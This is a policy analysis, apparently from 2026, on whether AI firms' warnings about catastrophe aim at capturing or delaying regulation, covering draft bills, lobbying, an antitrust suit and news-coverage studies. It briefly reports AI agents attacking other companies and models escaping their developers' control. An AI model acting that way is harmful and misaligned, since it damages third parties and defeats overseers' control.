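Sacks would rather discipline AI through product liability, the law that lets injured people sue manufacturers. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, pointed out that the European Union was about to do this, with strict liability rules starting on 9 December. A columnist made the same case in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), arguing that liability grows with the harm a product does, while the cost of an audit is fixed. The columnist added that Amodei's September essay didn't mention liability, but in November Amodei wrote that complying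 with safety rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Liability is a good answer to harms that a company can pay for, but not to human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect damages.

### The agency that already exists

CAISI, the federal office that already tests frontier models, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Anthropic takes in that much about every 80 minutes at its third-quarter pace. A House bill would make the office permanent and double its budget. Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, thinks the office will eventually need around $100 million a year.

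CAISI has other weaknesses besides funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that no company or federal agency has to follow its advice. In April the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent leader. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there had been asked to report informally to the White House.

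Conrad Stosz, who used to run CAISI, observed that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from it. That fits the deferral claim, because an existing body could start sooner than a new one, which would take years to build. But in 2023 Anthropic publicly asked Congress to give more money to CAISI's parent agency, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 60 organisations that asked Congress to make the office permanent. They may have stopped asking because they no longer trusted an office controlled by the White House, or because they preferred to choose their own examiners. Stosz's observation doesn't show which explanation is right.

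The White House asked for very little. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in late September Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and presented the voluntary accord that six companies signed.

### The October 2026 draft

Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would require large developers to test their models, publish the results, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents and submit to regular outside evaluation. Anthropic's spokesperson stressed these duties and the government's power to block dangerous models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

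Most of the dispute was over how hard that power would be to use. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and the bill's critics describe these conditions for stopping a model:

1. The model must pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage.
2. The danger must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.
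3. The Commerce Department must explain in detail why no lesser measure would prevent the harm.
4. A federal judge in Washington must agree, after considering the harm to the developer.

An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The company could pay the evaluator directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own authority.

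Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote that he was "viscerally angry at multiple points" while reading Anthropic's leaked draft bill. Mowshowitz reproduces his argument in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin objected that the draft would override state laws such as SB 53 and appeared to stop states and their courts from suspending a model, even to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Only the federal government would have that power, and Calvin called the threshold for using it "absurdly high." He concluded that people would be less protected from catastrophe than under existing law. Encode AI had sponsored SB 53, so the draft would have undone some of its own work, but Calvin's point about the courts doesn't depend on that. At the time, eight states were suing OpenAI and asking a court to forbid further testing of advanced models without adequate safeguards.

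Others had different complaints:

- Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own June framework. That framework had said Congress shouldn't override state laws without a rigorous federal system at least as strong as the framework's best measures.
- Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI objected that the government wouldn't license the evaluators. Companies could then shop for the cheapest and least bothersome audit.
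- Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would have fallen below the draft's damage threshold.

Bullock was nevertheless kinder than most. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had offered, although weaker than the FRONTIER Act on government rule-making and emergency shutdowns. He added that someone who took safety seriously might want those powers weaker, because a president could use them to punish a company he disliked. Anthropic had recently experienced this kind of power when a Commerce Department directive in June barred foreigners from using its two best models. The company, which says it had about 90 minutes' warning, couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it shut the models off for everyone.

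Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft turned ideas from the June framework into legal language and didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his answers to the main criticisms:

- **State laws:** preemption should be narrow, and the draft kept state rules on children, whistleblowers and liability. Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.
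- **Blocking models:** courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power could be abused, but the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used."
- **Damage threshold:** it came directly from California law, though it was probably time to reconsider it.
- **Recent incidents:** the draft already let a court halt a model that a company used only internally, and required a report when a model escaped and reached outside systems. Stricter proposals would follow.

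Cimino's defence of the threshold is weak. California uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to help define which risks a company must plan for, but the draft used them to determine when the government could act. A figure that is sensible for planning may be much too high for emergency action. Cimino also compared the blocking power to emergency rules on workplace safety. Mowshowitz answered that American workplace law lets a judge order an immediate halt without first notifying the company.

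On the whole, the draft supports the deferral claim. Anthropic warned the public that AI might kill everyone while privately proposing a law that would have made some dangerous models harder to stop. But it also proposed binding duties on itself, which a company interested only in delay would have avoided. The draft is poor evidence for capture, since its burdens fell on the largest developers and its preemption would have helped Anthropic's big rivals as much as Anthropic.

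### What Amodei asked for in November

Six weeks later, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei asked for much more. He proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace frontier development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that under these proposals the government could block a training run as well as a release, and that Amodei now wanted federal law to be mainly a "floor," leaving states free to be stricter in most areas. Parekh thinks the proposals together come close to requiring a licence to train frontier models.

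Sacks saw hypocrisy and asked, "Is Dario unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for?" The position had changed since the October draft, but towards stricter rules, after strong criticism from people who share Amodei's fears. Democrats had also just won both houses of Congress, so a weak bill had become less useful as a compromise. Requiring a licence to train fits the capture claim better than anything in the October draft, because companies without a licence couldn't compete at the frontier. How much the requirement protected the leaders would depend on whether challengers could get a licence on the same terms.

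OpenAI has been less specific about government's role. In September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills. But according to Parekh, when Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on AI's abilities in a November essay, published hours after Amodei's, they named no role for government and no means of enforcement.

Congress had passed none of this by early December. That month, Transformer reported that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrode stronger state laws. It also described two rival proposals, one to require approval before release and another to place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had been negotiating a bipartisan bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm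 Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) describes a separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow down or shut off its AI products.

### Chips and open-weight models

The limits on chip exports to China that Anthropic supports would hurt its competitors more directly than any of the safety bills would. Chinese developers have trouble getting enough advanced chips, so tighter limits mean fewer or weaker Chinese models. Chips that can't go to China can go to American data centres instead, including those Anthropic uses.

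The security argument for export controls on chips is that advanced AI could give an authoritarian government military power and better surveillance tools, and that it would be reckless for the United States to slow down if China simply caught up. Amodei has been asking for export controls since before he began calling for a slowdown, and his September plan paired tight controls with safety talks between the United States and China. Wilcox (2026), a critic, recalls that Amodei has compared selling such chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea."

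In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek was state-controlled, and suggested restricting the use of Chinese-made models. Security is a plausible reason to keep such models out of sensitive systems, but a broad ban would also remove cheap competitors from OpenAI's market.

Rules on open-weight models could do the same. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can strip out the safeguards. If such a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid, a regulator has to decide before publication whether to allow its release. That is a serious argument for stricter tests of the most capable open-weight models, but the companies that benefit most from such tests sell closed models. Jack Dorsey made this objection in a post that The Indian Express quotes: "Protecting a company's commercial advantage is not a 'safety goal.'"

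Wilcox accuses Anthropic of casting suspicion on open-weight models but doesn't name a bill that would ban them, and none of the laws in the first table would. General rules, such as a duty to be able to shut a model down, threaten them less directly. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* names Meta as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process, but the best open-weight models now come from China, and their developers would have even more to lose in the American market.

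### Lobbying and election money

According to federal disclosure reports, OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many issues besides AI, spent about $24 million in 2024. The reports list the bills that lobbyists discussed but not the positions they took, so they can't show whether a company asked for a stronger law or a weaker one.

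Election spending is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, launched in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main donors included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife. The group made Bores its first target because of the RAISE Act. Brockman gave the money personally, and OpenAI says the group doesn't speak for the company. Despite funding the group, Brockman co-signed an essay in November 2026 calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

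In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into its own political groups, then withdrew $25 million before the November election. Mowshowitz took the withdrawal as a sign that the opponents of regulation were losing ground. Groups may spend less than they announce, so the announced totals are a better guide to their ambitions than to their influence.

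The large AI companies are funding opposite sides of the same election, so they probably don't agree that strict rules would protect them. Anthropic's donation could still benefit Anthropic alone, but it helped candidates who might support tougher laws than the company wants.

### Which accusation fits which company

OpenAI's record fits the deferral claim best. It asked for regulation in general while trying to narrow the EU's law, opposing SB 1047 and seeking relief from state rules. Its position has shifted since the summer of 2026, when its agents attacked other companies. It has endorsed four specific California bills, which is harder to dismiss than a speech. Its request for limits on Chinese models fits the capture claim.

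Anthropic's record is mixed. It endorsed SB 53, which spared small firms, and opposed the ban on state laws even though the ban would have freed it from regulation. Neither position fits the accusations of capture or deferral well. The October draft does fit the accusation of deferral. Export controls and something like a licence to train could bring the advantages that the capture claim describes, but the dangers Amodei says he fears are also a reason to support both.

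Google opposed SB 1047 and lobbied for the ban on state laws, and Hassabis's proposed testing body would begin with voluntary reviews. This looks more like delaying regulation than capturing it, although a body that later made its tests mandatory could do both.

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz fit neither claim. They have mostly opposed strict rules without first raising alarm about AI. Both have an interest in opposing such rules, since Meta would have had to comply with most of these laws and Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that might grow large enough to be covered by them.

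## Is there evidence that the warnings have protected large companies from competition?

There is very little evidence so far. The two main studies of industry influence on AI policy found that companies mostly argued for weaker rules, and the first frontier AI laws are new and largely spare small firms. A European privacy law gives more reason for concern, because it helped the largest technology companies gain ground on small ones, at least for a few months. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers alleged in court that the leading companies' support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement not to compete.

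### What policy experts feared in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes 17 interviews that Wei held with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees worked in Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers didn't approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models.

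Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These were the most common answers:

| Kind of influence | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost America an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research |
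| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to a famous chief executive |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Wei and colleagues also count it as regulatory capture when a company weakens a rule. Most interviewees feared that companies would end up with weak rules or none, rather than with rules that protect them from competition.

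Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this was happening. A think tank executive said that AI developers hadn't yet commercialised their products, so building regulatory barriers around them wasn't a goal. An economist said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs."

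The executive's reason is out of date, now that Anthropic alone takes in billions of dollars a quarter. The economist's reason holds up better. A law that cost a company $10 million a year would cost 1% as much as a billion-dollar training run, so it would hardly keep a newcomer out. But this applies only to companies trying to build frontier models. A rule that also covered developers who spend a few million dollars on training could drive some of them out.

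A former congressional staffer said a large company could burden competitors more subtly by asking lawmakers to write its existing practices into law. The company would spend little more, while its competitors would have to catch up. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 looks a little like this, except that its main competitors already had similar policies and startups were largely exempt.

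Interviewees also worried that voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would set the terms for later laws. SB 53 gives this worry some support because it has companies write their own safety plans, but lenient rules don't keep competitors out of the market.

Some of the influence that interviewees described relied on reassurance. An expert at a technical research organisation said that industry figures who oppose regulation promote "the builders", who supposedly understand AI too well to be afraid of it. Policymakers who believe this have less reason to pass the strict rules that, according to the capture claim, large companies want.

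One of the clearest examples of a company seeking special treatment involved a startup, the French AI company Mistral. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who took a stake in the company and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it from some requirements. The oil quotas that Stigler described also favoured small firms.

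Wei and colleagues also questioned whether some people who complain about capture are sincere. They pointed out that companies make the accusation when it suits them, and their examples included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then at Meta.

Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. In early 2024 there was little to capture, because the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU weren't enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. The interviewees weren't a random sample, and they spoke more than two years before Amodei asked for government power to block models. The interviews are good evidence of what well-informed outsiders feared at the time, but some interviewees might well have changed their minds since.

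### A hundred news articles

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, including lobbying, political donations, ignoring existing laws and playing down risks. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found. Of the articles, 25 came from the researchers' own collection, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, each around an international AI summit.

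They found 249 instances in 89 of the articles. The most common category was attempts to shape public debate, followed by evasion of existing law, such as disputed readings of privacy, copyright and antitrust rules.

They also recorded how companies and officials justified this behaviour. These arguments appeared in 49 articles and fell into 11 groups, none of which was alarm about the dangers of AI. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Others included that regulation would harm the national interest or competitiveness, that rules were inconsistent, that lawmakers didn't understand the technology, and that the industry could regulate itself.

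If companies often used fear to obtain favourable rules, the sample would probably include examples. The first period began in the autumn when Andrew Ng and LeCun accused large companies of doing this. The researchers also wrote down the arguments in their own words before grouping them, so they could have recorded any appeals to fear they saw.

But the 27 mechanisms weren't well suited to finding it, because none of them describes a company asking for strict rules in order to burden its competitors. The closest ones concern companies that set technical standards through a consortium or a dominant market position. A researcher who read an exaggerated warning about a model's powers might have filed it under "hyping technologies", which covers claims about AI's abilities that lack evidence. So the study counts somewhat against the capture claim, but less than the list of 11 arguments alone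 would suggest.

The totals are also less reliable than they seem. Before discussing their answers, the two researchers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles. They agreed on at least one mechanism in 44 and on none in 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. For example, one researcher had marked a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government, but they removed the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. Discussion can correct mistakes like this, but another team could still have reached quite different totals.

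The choice of articles made an even larger difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but only 3% of the Reuters reports. People moving between government and industry jobs appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Because the researchers had deliberately collected articles about regulation and attempts to influence it, their higher figures can't show how common lobbying is. The Reuters figures can't either, because they measure how often journalists reported a practice, and much lobbying happens in private.

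Birhane and colleagues also count each instance of a mechanism whether or not it led to capture, so a company that lobbies against a bill and loses still adds one to the total. They write that they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. That may be right, but their counts can't establish it. Their Reuters sample also ends well before the calls for a slowdown in 2026, so it can't show whether companies have changed their arguments since.

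### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Neither study measured whether a rule made a market less competitive. Economists have done this for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied services such as advertising and visitor statistics.

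A week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so market concentration, which increases as large companies gain share, rose by 17%. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained the most. The overall change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

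Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites and found a similar pattern. Suppliers generally lost business, but Google lost less than the others and so increased its share. A law can therefore cost a large company money and still help it gain on its competitors, whether or not the company wanted the law. If the market became more concentrated after an AI law, that wouldn't by itself prove that anyone had captured the lawmakers.

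The GDPR applies to nearly every business that handles Europeans' personal data, with few exceptions for small ones. But SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act exempt small developers, so they avoid the most obvious way the GDPR could have hurt small companies.

But the small suppliers lost ground because websites stopped using them, and exempting small AI developers from the rules wouldn't entirely prevent customers from dropping them too. A hospital might feel safer with a model whose developer must by law publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. It might also demand the same documents from a startup that has no legal duty to produce them.

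This effect should be weaker for AI than it was for privacy. Under the GDPR, a regulator can hold a website responsible for what its suppliers do with visitors' data, which gives the website a strong reason to avoid suppliers it doesn't know. SB 53 puts its duties on the developer, so a customer takes on much less legal risk by choosing a small developer. Another law might make customers responsible too, in which case what happened after the GDPR took effect in 2018 would be a better guide.

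### Is a joint slowdown an illegal agreement?

Companies can also limit competition without a new law, by agreeing to compete less. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

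The complaint centres on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown and Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed with his proposals. The plaintiffs argue that, in doing so, the main competitors agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this makes a paid subscription worth less.

The plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement that month about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In it, they asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. The plaintiffs see the statement as a step towards an illegal agreement, but it also describes the problem the companies say they need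 help with, which is that each might want to slow down but be afraid to do so alone.

The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object only to private coordination, which they call a "shortcut" around individual accountability.

They don't accuse the companies of inventing the danger, either. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if self-serving agreements between powerful companies control its safety. He therefore agrees with the companies that AI is dangerous, but disagrees about who should manage the danger.

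The four companies didn't immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment the day after the filing, but two of their leaders had already addressed the legal question. Amodei wrote in his essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between laboratories. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but wrote that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

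These positions could matter in court. Amodei's request suggests that he saw a legal risk in private talks and wanted permission first. Altman's reply could be more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows he was willing to go ahead without permission. But Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in OpenAI's safety, which a company can do without coordinating its release dates with anyone.

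SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take the dispute to arbitration, a private process outside the courts. On 27 October, the subscribers urged the judge to refuse (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In mid-November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had denied the company's request to separate. That decision was about how the case should proceed, so it isn't evidence for or against the existence of the agreement.

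The plaintiffs must prove two difficult things. One is that the leaders agreed to do something. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but not from holding the same opinion or independently making the same decision. Four executives who publicly endorse an essay might have made a commitment, or might just have said they liked it. Private messages about who would delay which model, and by how long, would be much stronger evidence.

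The other is that subscribers lost something. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay. It delayed training in November, but announced the delay as its own decision. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents with its own models. If the companies secretly agreed in September to slow down, they do not seem to have followed the agreement closely.

A slowdown would let the companies spend less on computing power and research without falling behind each other. It would also help companies that refused to join. Meta's chief executive opposed an industry-wide slowdown, and Chinese developers weren't part of any agreement, so Meta and the Chinese developers could have used the time to catch up. Agreements to limit competition tend to collapse when strong competitors stay outside them.

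Governments could solve this problem for the companies by slowing the outsiders too, and the chip export controls and frontier limits that Amodei wants would do that. A critic could reasonably say that these measures would make a slowdown both possible and profitable for the companies. But someone who sincerely feared AI would ask for the same measures, because a slowdown that leaves out the least careful developer might make the world more dangerous.

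In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers to a question about AI in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies could learn which conversations are legally safe but still face lawsuits if they went further. An exemption would remove some of the threat of lawsuits, so its wording would matter. Competitors could share information about a model's attempt to escape, or how to stop such attempts, without reducing competition much. If they could also discuss prices, release dates or how much computing power each would buy, the exemption would protect them from the competition that antitrust law is meant to preserve.

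### What market data could show

The laws are too new to have had much measurable effect. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and the RAISE Act hasn't taken effect yet.

Market shares alone would be misleading. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, when SB 53 was in force, but it would be absurd to credit a disclosure law for that. Customers wanted its models. Better evidence would show whether the rules themselves made it harder to compete:

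- Compliance costs. Companies could report what they spend on safety plans, incident reports and audits. If the capture claim is right, smaller developers should spend a much larger share of their revenue on these than the leaders do, including work that customers demand of exempt companies.
- Behaviour near the thresholds. If the duties are a serious burden, some developers should keep their revenue just below $500 million, train models with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations, or sell themselves to a larger company before they cross the line.
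- New competitors. Fewer companies should try to build frontier models after a law takes effect than before, once an analyst has allowed for the rising cost of chips and training. Investors who turned such a company down could say whether regulation was the reason.
- Open-weight models. Developers should stop publishing weights, or keep their models out of places with strict rules, and give the law as their reason.
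- Prices. A leader that gains by raising its rivals' costs should be able to charge more for a model of the same quality. If prices keep falling and competitors keep catching up, the rules probably aren't protecting it.

Even with good data, statistical tests would be weak because so few companies build frontier models. The strictest proposals would cover only four or five companies, and one company's success or failure could change the result. Comparing places would also be difficult, since the leading developers sell the same models almost everywhere.

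Evidence about how particular clauses got into a law might therefore be more useful. It would be a strong case of capture if a company privately asked for a clause that hurt its smaller competitors, used fear of catastrophe to persuade lawmakers, and got the clause adopted over the objections of independent experts. The company's correspondence with lawmakers and successive drafts of the bill could show whether this happened. Anthropic's leaked draft bill is one such document.

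## What do news organisations gain from alarm, and what do they report?

News organisations may profit from fear of AI even though they don't sell AI models. They earn much of their money from advertising and subscriptions, which depend on attracting readers. An editor could gain from a frightening headline about AI without caring whether it helped any AI company.

### Do frightening headlines attract readers?

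Most online users spend less than five minutes a month on the top 25 news sites combined, according to an estimate cited by Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. To find out what attracts readers, they used records from Upworthy, an American website that at its peak reached more people than the New York Times. Between January 2013 and April 2015, Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks.

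Robertson and colleagues analysed 12,448 of these experiments, which tested 53,699 headlines that people saw more than 205 million times. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

Negative words in headlines increase clicks, but only slightly. The average headline got about 1,390 clicks for every 100,000 views, and one more negative word would have added about 32. Other differences between headlines mattered much more. In one experiment, one headline drew over four times as many clicks as the other.

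Words associated with fear made people slightly less likely to click, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Sad words made people slightly more likely to click, and angry words had no clear effect. If the same is true of AI news, a headline about human extinction might attract fewer readers than one about a family harmed by a chatbot.

Sharing may work differently from clicking. Robertson and colleagues note that earlier research had linked fear and anger to sharing, which is public, whereas clicking is private. If people prefer to share negative stories, journalists would have a reason to write more of them, according to *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*.

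The Upworthy experiments leave a lot open about AI coverage:

- They ended more than seven years before ChatGPT appeared, and AI wasn't among the topics the researchers identified. However, negative words had the strongest effect on stories about government and the economy, and a lot of AI news is about those subjects.
- Upworthy compared headlines for one story at a time. Its records can't show whether a story about AI causing a disaster would attract more readers than one about AI curing a disease.
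- A click isn't a subscription. A newspaper that frightened its readers every day might get more clicks and still lose subscribers who found it hysterical.

### Warnings before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India, and were published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022.

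The researchers used software to label the kind of situation, or "frame", that each sentence about AI described. For example, a sentence about artists warning people against AI-generated images contains a *Warning* frame with the artists as its speaker. After the launch, *Warning* frames tripled as a share of all frames. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

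The number of AI articles grew from about 132 a month to 842, much faster than the share containing danger-related language. These figures imply that the number of articles with such language on the 18 sites rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Around four-fifths of that increase would have happened even if the share had stayed at 37.7%, because journalists were writing more about AI.

"Danger" was also a broad category that included crime and deception, and some of the sentences described AI preventing harm. So the researchers read 400 of these danger-related sentences themselves. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after. Much of the change came from specific abuses, such as fraud and exam cheating. Vague threats roughly doubled, to nearly 30% of the danger-related sentences.

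Ryazanov and colleagues describe the later coverage as much more alarmist. Their sample ended on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement and a few weeks after Hinton left Google, so even an accurate report of Hinton's warning would have made the coverage look more alarmist. To show that journalists exaggerated, a study would have to compare their articles with what the speakers had said or what the evidence supported. The researchers also found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones, so they could have somewhat overstated the growth in coverage.

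### How often do articles mention extinction?

The largest of these studies, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, dated from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could fall into more than one.

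| Kind of risk | All regions | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI and harm to mental health | 14.2% | 14.1% | 16.0% |
| Content safety, such as AI-generated child abuse images | 8.3% | 7.6% | 11.5% |
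| Existential, including loss of control over AI | 7.2% | 6.7% | 9.0% |

These are percentages of the articles that reported a harm, but existential risk appeared in fewer than 3% of all the AI articles in the sample. Environmental damage appeared even less often, in 1.9% of the articles about harms. Societal risks came first in all six world regions, and existential risk was least common in African coverage.

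The exact figures are uncertain, despite the decimal places. When the researchers checked GPT-4o on 1,060 examples, it often disagreed with them, and it put about 15% of the examples in a category that was plainly wrong. The researchers kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the examples they had labelled. If it missed three in ten mentions of existential risk, the true share might be about 10% rather than 7%, still far below the share for societal risks.

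The sample also has gaps, since the researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. They counted a front-page investigation the same as a brief item that few people read, so their percentages don't show how much attention readers gave each risk.

Allaham and colleagues concluded that news coverage focused more on harms people were already experiencing than on public figures' warnings about superintelligence. That was a fair description of coverage up to October 2024. Coverage of existential risk may well have increased after the events of 2026, but their sample ended too early to measure any increase.

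### Left-wing and right-wing outlets

Right-wing outlets were somewhat more likely to mention existential risk. It appeared in 9.1% of their articles about AI harms, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. (The ratings of political leaning came from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.)

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covered six countries over the same period and examined the political leaning of news outlets in the United States. Its American sample contained 7,893 articles about AI's harms from 69 news sites, but fewer than 500 came from right-wing outlets. Because both studies drew on the same news database, they are not independent confirmations.

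In the American sample, 43.1% of right-wing articles covered deliberate misuse of AI, a larger share than in any other group of outlets. Some right-wing outlets warned that the government would use AI to push a left-wing agenda, while left-wing outlets warned that AI could "elevate extremist content." Social, economic and environmental harm appeared in 36.7% of left-wing articles and 25.7% of right-wing ones.

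The two sides also meant different things by AI safety. Left-wing outlets mostly discussed unreliable systems with weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets discussed mass harm, extinction and loss of control. Allaham and colleagues illustrated this contrast with examples but didn't count how often each meaning appeared.

This pattern suggests that outlets chose to cover the AI dangers their readers already worried about. Outlets that want to keep their audience have a reason to do that, whatever AI companies say. The pattern also means that talk of extinction wasn't mainly a left-wing cause in the press, although critics on the right often present it as one. Trump's dismissal of the danger in 2026 may have changed this.

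### Whom do journalists quote?

Journalists can spread a company's message just by quoting its executives. *An industry-led debate*, a 2018 report by Brennen and colleagues for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, examined eight months of British AI coverage. Nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities.

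Ryazanov and colleagues describe a later study by Brennen that found a similar concentration in 30 years of American and British coverage. The ten most cited AI experts received 70% of the attention. Industry experts received more attention than academics, and only 6% of the experts were women. Much of the coverage also came from a small group of journalists. In another study that Ryazanov and colleagues review, one reporter, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles.

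After ChatGPT appeared, the sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied quoted people more often and referred more often to executives and political leaders. This would help a company spread optimism as much as alarm. Most of the pre-ChatGPT studies that Ryazanov and colleagues review found AI coverage positive overall. Relying on companies for news produced cheerful stories when those companies mainly announced new products, and it produces worrying ones when several chief executives call for a slowdown.

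People who dismiss the danger also benefit from journalists' interest in the powerful. Trump's phone call with Jensen Huang, for example, was news because of who they were. Advocacy groups and people harmed by AI rarely get attention so easily.

### Who pays for AI reporting?

Donors who are worried about AI pay the salaries of some journalists who cover it. The best-known source of this money is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022. According to its *Fellowship* page, it trains reporters for three months, then places them in a newsroom for nine. It pays most of them $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and the cost of living. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

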